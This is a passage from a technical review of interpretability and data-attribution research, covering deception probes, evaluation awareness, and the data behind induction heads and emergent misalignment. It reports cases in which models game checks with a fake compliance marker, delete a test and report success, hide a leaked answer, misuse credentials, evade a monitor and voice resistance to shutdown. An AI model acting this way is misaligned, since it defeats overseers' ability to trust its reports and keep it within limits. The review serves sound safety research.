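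Minder and colleagues attribute the clear signal to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards baking on every input. When they removed this shift from three models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. They also found that broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace of this kind. A tool that succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore fail on a model whose objective developed during broader training.

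Their own results suggest a partial remedy, which is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding one piece for every ten narrow examples greatly weakened the signal, and with equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. But the mixture sometimes weakened the planted beliefs too, so a harder auditing game may also have a less convincing target. AuditBench is another partial remedy, because it includes a group of models on which nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat alone. Those models are still products of narrow fine-tuning, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

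Testing on behaviours that nobody planted avoids this problem. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program built CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviours in language models and explains them by editing prompts and measuring what changes. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the conversation. Predicting an edit's effect differs from finding a hidden objective, but the result gives some support to the concern that tools for reading activations look more useful on planted behaviours than they are on natural ones.

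## Diagnosing deception

A model deceives someone if it represents a statement as false, or a fact as hidden from that person, and produces its output because the output will mislead them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) similarly defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Much of the research instead concerns lying, which only requires the model to state something it represents as false.

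False statements can also have more innocent causes. Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

| Explanation | Why the model answers "Sydney" | Change that should alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Its weights associate Australia's capital with the wrong city | Giving it a reliable source |
| Imitation | It is playing a character who would say so | Telling it to drop the character |
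| Habit | Training attached the answer to a cue in the prompt | Removing the cue |
| Deception | The answer will mislead the user | Telling it that the user already knows the capital |

Habits are particularly hard to tell from deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have some idea of what its owner believes, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Checking whether it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical could help show which.

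Smith and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a language model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have worked out how to hide its reasons, or acquired a reflex to write harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

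The researchers who built the loan model chose its data and rewards, but both explanations remain possible. Deception is defined by what a model represents and why it produces an output, which are facts about its computation. Training data can make one explanation more plausible, but it cannot settle a particular case by itself.

### A tool that returned the wrong answer

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes misreported what its tools had returned. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result and did not mention the discrepancy. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user but also required it to report results accurately.

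Although this looks like a lie about the tool, and some of the features active inside the model related to deception, an attribution graph later suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already computed the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active there. When it wrote its report, it attended to both this cached answer and the tool's 492, and the cached answer had the stronger effect.

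The timing of the deception signals supports this account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations in words. The descriptions referred to deception at the misreported answer, "491", but not at the tokens before it. A model chooses each token using activations at earlier positions, so a state that first appears at "491" could not have caused that choice. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

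Such descriptions contain many errors and can easily miss a plan, so the graph is the stronger evidence. But the graph only estimates causes from gradients. A direct test would suppress the cached answer and check whether the model then outputs 492.

The cached answer also explains only the choice of "491". At the next token, a description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as whether the output was really 491. So the model apparently had information that its report was false, and the cached answer does not explain why it didn't correct the report.

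Training data would have been little help here. Even if a search had found thousands of examples of an assistant silently correcting a faulty tool, those examples might have taught the model to trust its own arithmetic, or to keep discrepancies from users.

### A false claim of compliance

A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, looks much more like deception. The task instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts, but the model wrote a script with macros. In the first lines, it set a variable called No_macro_used to "True". Nothing in the script used the variable. According to Anthropic, the activation verbaliser described the variable as a "compliance marker" meant for potential checkers and as a trick to get past automatic code checks. The model's written output contained no reasoning about a grader.

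In the rigged-tool case, the model had a reason to write 491 whether or not anyone would read it. But a false label that does nothing in the program is hard to explain except by its effect on a reader. The descriptions at the label's tokens also mentioned misleading a checker. This is suggestive evidence for both parts of the definition, but Anthropic did not test whether the unspoken reasoning about a grader caused the model to add the label. The model might instead have added it out of habit, for example if earlier training had rewarded such labels.

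The evidence was more mixed in a second case. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying one, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Sparse autoencoder features indicated rule-breaking, but not specifically awareness of a grader. The prompt also specified that most of the reward came from passing the tests, so a verbaliser could mention grading just because the activations carried information about the prompt.

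Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example of a possible causal test. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. As in their test with the rhyming couplet, the researchers changed the model's activations by editing a description, this time replacing the reward with a penalty. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, which supports the claim that the information about rewards affected the answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

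An active feature can also have the opposite effect from the one its name suggests. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then tried ordinary methods instead of refusing. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. Similarly, a deception feature that is active during a lie might not promote the lie, and might even make it less likely.

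The clearest case of concealment came from an early version of Mythos Preview and depended less on such tools. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. It then submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error around it, writing in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active after it saw the answer. The features help distinguish the accident from the cover-up that followed, and the model's reasoning states the purpose of the cover-up. Such text can be wrong about the computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of addition was, but here it is consistent with the features and the behaviour.

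### Unspoken awareness of tests

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test can mislead its evaluators without stating anything false. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is not deception in itself, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness becomes a serious problem for an audit when the model gives no sign of it.

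In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model blackmails him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often the model was aware of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and generated a description of the activation at each token. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Two of 50 real coding sessions also met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

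A rule that needs only one positive description out of 50 is sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of responses by chance:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049

Results only slightly above 5% are therefore weak evidence. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because the 50 tokens rarely included the few where the model mentioned its suspicion.

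These measurements can't be checked against ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model takes its situation to be. The researchers instead checked whether the measure changed as expected when they changed the situation. It was generally higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when they strengthened a direction in activation space associated with tests and fell when they weakened it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. These checks support using the measure to compare one evaluation with another, but they don't show that a score of 20% means the model recognised a test 20% of the time.

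Anthropic made similar measurements on Mythos Preview after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing. The model showed no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of its turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, mostly without expressing it. In real coding sessions, the share showing awareness was about 0.3%. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, and without ground truth the researchers could not tell which was more accurate.

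Behavioural tests can measure whether a model can recognise an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute showed Claude Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, each with one evaluation and one real interaction, and the model picked the evaluation 80% of the time. Yet it mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.3% of the institute's own test interactions. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it has not recognised one, but a model that can spot an evaluation when asked may not do so unprompted.

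Changing a model's activations can show whether its awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When Anthropic weakened representations related to tests and monitoring in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Recognising tests therefore probably made this model look a little safer than it was, but the experiment found no serious deception hidden by good behaviour in tests.

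### A plea against shutdown

Evidence about training data has a more limited role, and a result from 2023 shows how people can read too much into it. Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to trace a response in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), reports that for the model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared strings of words with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential texts dealt with related themes, including survival instinct and AIs with humanlike emotions.

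The researchers also translated the response into Korean and Turkish, and measured how strongly the ten English texts that most influenced the original also influenced the translations. This influence was considerably stronger in larger models, which is good evidence that larger models generalise from the meaning of a text as well as its wording.

Even if a model's plea not to be shut down came from stories about AI, whether it was only role-play depends on the computation that produced it. From the same stories, a model could learn to imitate an AI that fears being switched off, or it could learn to treat its own continuation as a goal and choose actions that serve it. Data attribution might rank the stories high in either case. To find out which the model learned, a researcher could give it tasks in which a plea would be out of character but avoiding shutdown would still be possible, and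 examine the computation behind any action it took.

Grosse and colleagues regarded imitation as the simpler explanation, and took the lack of influential texts about complex plans as weak evidence against sophisticated planning. But they did not rule planning out, because the influence behind a general ability to plan could be spread over so many texts that none would rank near the top.

Evidence about training data is more useful for finding out what makes such behaviour more or less common. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compares the behaviour of older Claude models after training on different kinds of material. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour almost to zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also reduced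 misbehaviour. Training on situations close to those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

These experiments changed the training data and measured the result, so they support a causal claim about how the data affect behaviour, which a developer needs when choosing what to train on. They do not explain any single response. A lower rate of misbehaviour could mean that the model no longer tends to deceive, or that it has learned to recognise a certain kind of test. The poor transfer from test-like training shows why this difference matters.

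Comparing checkpoints can also narrow down when a behaviour arose. Anthropic took conversations in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misconduct, and had both the finished model and its pretrained version continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks noticeably more often than the pretrained one, but deceived and concealed modestly less often. The pretrained model therefore already had some tendency to deceive. The comparison is imperfect because the finished model had written the start of each conversation, which may have nudged the pretrained one towards misconduct.

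### Probes for deception

Attribution graphs and verbalisers are too slow to check every response in ordinary use. A probe needs very little computation per token, so researchers have tried to build one that detects deception directly. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe an influential example, trained on activations recorded while a model stated facts under instructions to be either honest or dishonest. The probe scores each token of a new response, and the response counts as deceptive if the average score passes a threshold. They chose a threshold intended to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary answers, and reported that the probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

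*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a discrepancy in the published code, which set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers instead of the average score of each answer. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on a set of role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

As with probes for backdoors, false alarms are a problem when the target is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the corrected probe, with its 1% false positive rate, will raise about 14 false alarms for every deceptive response it finds. The 1% rate applies only to text like the ordinary answers used to set the threshold, and may be higher for other text.

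Testing a probe properly requires models that are known to lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained for this purpose and found little evidence that most of them represented the truth they were supposedly hiding. They therefore trained 13 new models and kept only responses in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One model had learned to treat every user as a woman. It used feminine word endings when translating a user's sentence into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender when asked.

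The probes did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. The table shows the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
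| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the lie. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked lies above honest responses about 75% of the time on these models, well above its balanced accuracy, so much of its failure came from a threshold that no longer suited the model.

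A probe may also be detecting something other than lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Of eight earlier probes, most separated the true answers from the false ones well. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 fell from 0.86 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

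Another of their tests suggests why probes can flag honest answers as deceptive. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers supplied the right answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored worse than chance on such examples, so they tended to classify the true answer as the lie because it disobeyed an instruction. In use, such a probe could flag a model for being truthful when it has been instructed to mislead someone.

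von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which obeying an instruction meant giving a false answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama with the shared character prompts. This is a substantial improvement in detecting falsehood, but the probe deliberately treats a role-played falsehood as a lie, because a user could be misled either way. An alarm from it would not distinguish imitation from deception. Other confounding cues probably remain too. On one model, an earlier probe passed all the tests for known confounders almost perfectly and still did far worse than guessing on the character prompts.

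A single probe may not suit every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the wording of the system prompts used to produce the training examples. Probes matched to a particular kind of deception did better than any general probe, but an auditor must know which kind to expect in order to choose a matched one.

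Censored models let researchers test methods for detecting deception on false answers they did not have to plant. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), probes detected untruthful responses effectively and quickly, but asking the same model to classify its own response also worked well. Asking the model works only if it classifies its response honestly, which an investigator cannot assume of a model that deceives strategically.

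## Tracing a mechanism back to the data that built it

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, saved during its training, sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first looked at the model's activations, which led them to a likely cause in the training data.

### From a language switch to faulty training pairs

In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. It still did so when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the switch to Russian did not depend on that word. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and described the user as someone whose real first language was Russian.

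The researchers then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The comparison matters because such descriptions contain many false claims, and a verbaliser that mentioned foreign languages at random would not have matched the language of the reply each time.

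Because the language appeared before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples were faulty, pairing a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs can reduce its loss by guessing the original language from small traces in the English wording, which would explain the apparent fixation on the user's native language. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

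| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model represents a native language for the user before it replies | Descriptions of activations in five conversations |
| The switch to Russian does not depend on the word "vodka" | Changing the word and running the model again |
| The training data contained English prompts with foreign-language responses | Inspecting the data |
| Those pairs caused the switching | Retraining without them, which the researchers do not report |

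The case for the last claim is still fairly strong, since the researchers predicted an unusual fault before they found it. But other data could have had the same effect, such as real conversations in which someone wrote in English and got an answer in their first language. Retraining without the faulty pairs, from a checkpoint saved before the model saw them, would have shown how much of the switching they caused. The researchers could also have compared deleting the pairs with translating the responses into English, to separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the foreign text. To show that the model's representation of the language led to the switch, they would have had to suppress that representation and see whether the model answered in English.

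Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a failure they call answer thrashing. The model's calculations kept giving the right answer, 24, but it repeatedly wrote 48. Before they used the autoencoder to investigate, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorized maths problems with wrong answers.

### The data behind induction heads

A search like this depends on a good guess about what to look for. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) instead scores training examples by their estimated effect on one component of a model. The paper mainly studies induction heads, which complete repeated sequences such as "Aunt Sally".

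This takes at least two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Sally" also carries the information that "Aunt" came before. When "Aunt" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position after the earlier "Aunt" and copies the token there, "Sally". Induction heads are convenient to study because researchers can measure this copying directly and because the heads form over a fairly short period of training.

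The method changes the influence function in two ways. To score a training example z, Chen and colleagues replace the output with a measure of how well the head does its job, f, and use only the gradients and curvature of the head's own weights:

influence of z on the head = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z), calculated over the head's weights only

For an induction head, f is calculated on a repeated block of random tokens. At each token that has occurred before, it measures how much the head's output raises the score of the token that followed last time. Because the tokens are random, a head can't get a high f just by predicting words that usually go together. For a previous-token head, f is the average attention weight from each token to the one before it.

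Using only the head's weights saves computation but ignores indirect effects. A document that helps form the previous-token head should also help the induction head that depends on it, but the score for the induction head doesn't include this contribution.

Chen and colleagues tested the scores by retraining four open Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They kept the original settings, data order and random seeds. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from the thousand training steps in which its strongest induction head formed, and selected the top 100,000 (about 10%). In one experiment, they ignored the gradients of these sequences during training. In another, they inserted extra copies of them shortly before the head would normally form.

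Ignoring the selected sequences delayed or weakened the heads' development, and adding copies sped it up. Ignoring or copying randomly chosen sequences had almost no effect. The pattern held in all four models and for both kinds of head, so these are causal results about the data and not just estimates.

The highest-scoring sequences were full of repetition. They included LaTeX source, XML files with long blocks of encoded characters, program code, database records, and junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". But the scores reflected more than repetition. The researchers also tried adding other sequences that matched these in source, variety, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and the effect was smaller.

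They also tested whether the structure of the text mattered more than its content. The language model DeepSeek-V3 extracted patterns from the smallest model's top 2,000 sequences and wrote programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text during the formation period raised the four models' induction scores at the end of that period by about 10% to 16%. Patterns from the smallest model worked better on the largest model than patterns from the largest model itself.

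### The pace of formation and its outcome

The heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the researchers removed the high-scoring sequences or duplicated them. The sequences affected only how quickly the heads developed, although Chen and colleagues describe them as necessary for that development. The induction score rose noticeably even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the formation period.

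The timing of the sequences also mattered little. High-scoring sequences were spread evenly through training, so the abrupt rise in the score does not seem to have come from the model having just read some especially useful documents. The researchers replaced the high-scoring sequences from the period of rapid formation with ones from earlier or later in training, and these worked too. They conclude that the model accumulates small contributions from many texts until the head forms.

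A rough calculation shows how this could change when the head forms but not whether it forms. In the smallest model, the top 10% of sequences supplied up to half of all positive influence. If the contributions added up, removing those sequences would halve the rate of progress and double the time the head takes to form. Including each one twice would make progress 1.5 times as fast and shorten the time by a third.

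Measuring a single head can also be misleading. In the 160-million-weight model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention, while other heads became stronger. An investigator who followed only that head might conclude that the model had lost an ability that had moved to other heads.

Chen and colleagues also found that in-context learning improved and worsened along with the induction heads. They measured in-context learning by how much better the model predicts tokens late in a long passage than at the beginning. They present the result as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge possible confounders. Repetitive text could also train other components that use earlier context, so changing the text can't show that the heads were responsible. Crosbie and Shutova provide better evidence for that claim. They removed induction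 heads from trained models, which made the models worse at learning from examples in the prompt.

### Preventing a circuit from forming

A different experiment did prevent the heads from forming. It builds on susceptibilities, a method that *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced for linking parts of a model to patterns in its data. A susceptibility is the rate at which some measure of a component would change if the training data shifted slightly towards a particular kind of text.

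Baker and colleagues estimate susceptibilities from a single checkpoint, without retraining. A program makes many small random changes to the weights of one attention head, favouring changes that keep the model's average loss L low. For each change, it also records the loss ℓ on a particular token in its context. The head's susceptibility to that token is

−covariance(L − L₀, ℓ − L)

where L₀ is the average loss before the changes. The researchers then subtract the head's average value across tokens. A negative result means that changes which harm the model overall also tend to make this token harder to predict, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive result suggests that the head works against it. In a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights, the pattern of these values separated the induction circuit from the other heads.

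Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change in the data has approximately this effect:

change in the components = χ × change in the data

A researcher can therefore choose a change in the components and solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it. For the induction circuit, that mainly means giving more or less weight to tokens that complete a repeated sequence, such as "cat" in the second "the cat" of a passage.

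Wang and Murfet trained 16 models of the same design, multiplying the loss on the selected tokens by a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models at each weight. With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and became stronger. Models with the ordinary weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

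This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' because the interventions differed greatly in size. Chen and colleagues removed about a tenth of the sequences during a limited period, which left plenty of repetition in the rest. Wang and Murfet removed the reward for predicting repeated sequences wherever their method detected them. So an induction head forms only if the data contains enough repetition, but the repetition doesn't have to come from a particular set of documents.

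The experiment shows that susceptibilities measured on a finished model identified tokens that matter during training. This is more informative than the absence of induction heads, which is unsurprising when a model gains little from predicting repeated text. Both studies used small models, and Wang and Murfet's had attention heads but no perceptrons.

### Changing which algorithm a model learns

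Wang and Murfet also changed the data to influence which of two algorithms a network learned. In the sorting experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, networks trained on the same data learned different methods depending on their initial weights. Wang and Murfet studied a similar case, in which a transformer must classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. For example, "(())" is correct, but "())(" is not, because its third bracket closes nothing.

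The training data left out strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. The omitted strings show which method it uses, because only a model that counts accepts them. Of 100 models trained on the original data, most counted and some checked the nesting. Their average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%.

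To decide which strings to add, the researchers used a measure from statistical learning theory called the local learning coefficient, λ. It is lower when the weights can move further without raising the loss. For two solutions A and B that fit the training data equally well, the theory gives approximate odds of

odds of A against B = n^(λ_B − λ_A)

where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, for instance, the odds in favour of A would be 100 to 1. A researcher who wants models to learn A can therefore look for data that raise λ for B. The theory describes an idealised form of learning, and Wang and Murfet note that it is still a hypothesis that ordinary training favours the same solutions.

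They first added strings that were correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Both algorithms reject these strings, so the new examples don't directly rule out either one. All 100 models trained on this data learned to count, and they averaged 0.4% accuracy on the omitted strings. As predicted, the added strings raised λ for models that check the nesting and hardly changed it for those that count.

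The researchers then tried to shift models toward checking the nesting by training them on strings that had nearly equal numbers of brackets. The average accuracy rose to 49.7%, so more models checked the nesting. The researchers had predicted that the new strings would raise λ for models that count, but the strings lowered it for all the models, and more for those that check nesting. Retraining therefore confirms that both changes in the data affected which algorithm the models learned, but it supports the explanation for only one of the changes.

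### From a trait to the examples that strengthen it

The causes of broader behaviour are harder to trace because no single head or circuit is an obvious target. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained on insecure code or bad medical advice can give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

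An ordinary influence function has to start from one of those answers, including its incidental wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start instead from a direction in activation space that represents the trait. If v is the direction and a(x) is the activation on a test prompt and response x, their method uses the influence formula with

f = v · a(x)

The score estimates a training example's effect on how strongly the model represents the trait, rather than on the probability of certain words. The trait's direction can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature.

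One test response gave violent advice about revenge, but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Grouping the influential training examples by topic showed that ordinary influence functions favoured topics such as legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence favoured slavery and racism, conspiracy theories, and crime.

The main experiments used persona vectors, which are directions associated with character traits such as evil or flattery. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues had shown that these vectors can help identify harmful fine-tuning data without any influence calculation. Their score compares the response in a training example with the one the model would have given to the same prompt:

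projection difference = v · (activation on the training response − activation on the model's own response)

A faster version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own response, so it can rank examples differently from the projection difference. In an invented example, one training response scores 3.0 along the evil direction and the model's own response to the same prompt scores 2.8. For another prompt, the scores are 2.0 and 0.1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher (1.9 against 0.2) because training on it would change the model's usual behaviour more.

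Kowal and colleagues show that both scores are rough approximations of Concept Influence, derived by ignoring the curvature of the loss and the way different inputs depend on shared weights. Scoring 1,000 examples is much faster with either approximation than with Concept Influence.

| Method | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
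| Vector filter | 57 |

The paper's twentyfold speed-up applies only to the vector filter. Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function, and the times for both exclude computing the inverse curvature.

### Testing the scores on emergent misalignment

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or maths solutions with mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

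Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the rating in every setting, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training only on high-scoring examples raised the rating. With insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on only the top-ranked examples.

Some of that increase may have come from leaving out the harmless half of the data. Testing whether the ranking picks out the worst of the bad examples would require comparing it with a random selection of bad examples. This problem affects the comparison between methods less, because they all ranked the same mixture.

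The fast approximations worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions, but were much less reliable when the subjects differed. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. This is probably because the original model doesn't represent a wrong calculation as evil, even if training on many of them makes it behave worse. The approximations measure how the original model represents a text, whereas Concept Influence also estimates how training on the text would change the weights.

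On a more realistic dataset, the simplest method did best. OpenAssistant is a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on its English conversations raised the model's score on a test of following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. A model trained only on the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest also scored 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. The vector filter works well when toxic data resembles the behaviour it encourages, as is probably the case here.

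In a summary of the research, Kowal and colleagues note that the fast methods need only the original model, so a developer can screen data before fine-tuning. They also report using features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to identify training examples that planted a sleeper agent's trigger. This required no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

These retraining experiments show that the selected examples affect the trait, but not that they do so by strengthening the persona vector. Showing that would require suppressing the vector in the fine-tuned model and checking whether the model's answers improve.

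### Estimates without retraining

The evidence is weaker for larger models and for most features. Chen and colleagues also applied their method to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain them because that would have taken too much computation. The top sequences for induction heads contained lists, tables and repeated templates, which is plausible given the results on small models. Nobody has tested whether removing these sequences would delay the formation of the heads.

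They also scored training text for two sparse autoencoder features in a small Pythia model. The top-scoring passages contained LaTeX for a feature that responds to LaTeX, and many line breaks for a feature that responds to line breaks. Such passages would activate the features strongly whether or not the features were learned from them, so only retraining could show that they are the sources.

Susceptibilities have a similar limitation when researchers use them only to describe a model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in the smallest Pythia model and found 510 interpretable groups, 50.8% of which matched sparse autoencoder features. The agreement suggests that the two methods detect some of the same structure, but it doesn't show which training text created that structure. The paper leaves experiments that change the data to later work.

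### An exact account of one training run

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, avoid approximating the effect of each training step. Their method follows a whole training run and divides a prediction exactly among the training examples, the weights and the steps. At each step, the training program moves the weights a short distance, and that movement is a sum of contributions from individual examples. Multiplying each contribution by the average gradient of the prediction along the movement gives its effect on the prediction. Adding up these effects gives

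final prediction = initial prediction + Σ effects of each example through each weight at each step + effect of weight decay

Weight decay is a standard adjustment that keeps shrinking the weights slightly. TracIn, which follows saved checkpoints, is similar to Eichin and colleagues' formula but uses the gradient at single points instead of the average along each step. Their formula reproduced every decision of a small transformer trained on modular addition when they averaged over 100 points per step, but only 74.8% when they used 10.

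An exact division of credit among training examples still doesn't predict what would happen without one of them. In the earlier model y = wx, fitted to (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 6), the three points keep pushing on w after training has brought it to its best value of 1.714, but their pushes cancel. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the three losses added together, another 100 steps would add 0.29 to the first point's total contribution to w, subtract 2.86 from the second's and add 2.57 to the third's. The value of w wouldn't change, and neither would the result of leaving out a point and refitting the line. The contributions correctly describe what happened during the run, but they depend on how long it continued.

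The full calculation is also very large, with up to 10¹⁴ separate effects for each output in a run of 10,000 steps, 10,000 examples and a million weights, so in practice researchers add the effects up over layers, groups of examples or stretches of training. Eichin and colleagues tested their scores for weights by setting the low-scoring weights in a small image classifier to zero. Even with most of its weights removed, the classifier stayed closer to the original than one pruned by a standard method. This result supports the scores for weights but doesn't test the scores for training examples.

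Eichin and colleagues used the method to describe how networks develop. In a transformer that grokked modular addition, they found a late phase in which the input embeddings and the final layers adjusted to an intermediate representation the network had already learned. In EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, the outer layers' perceptrons dominated learning at first, and attention in the middle layers became more important later.

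### Training pairs that change how a model refuses

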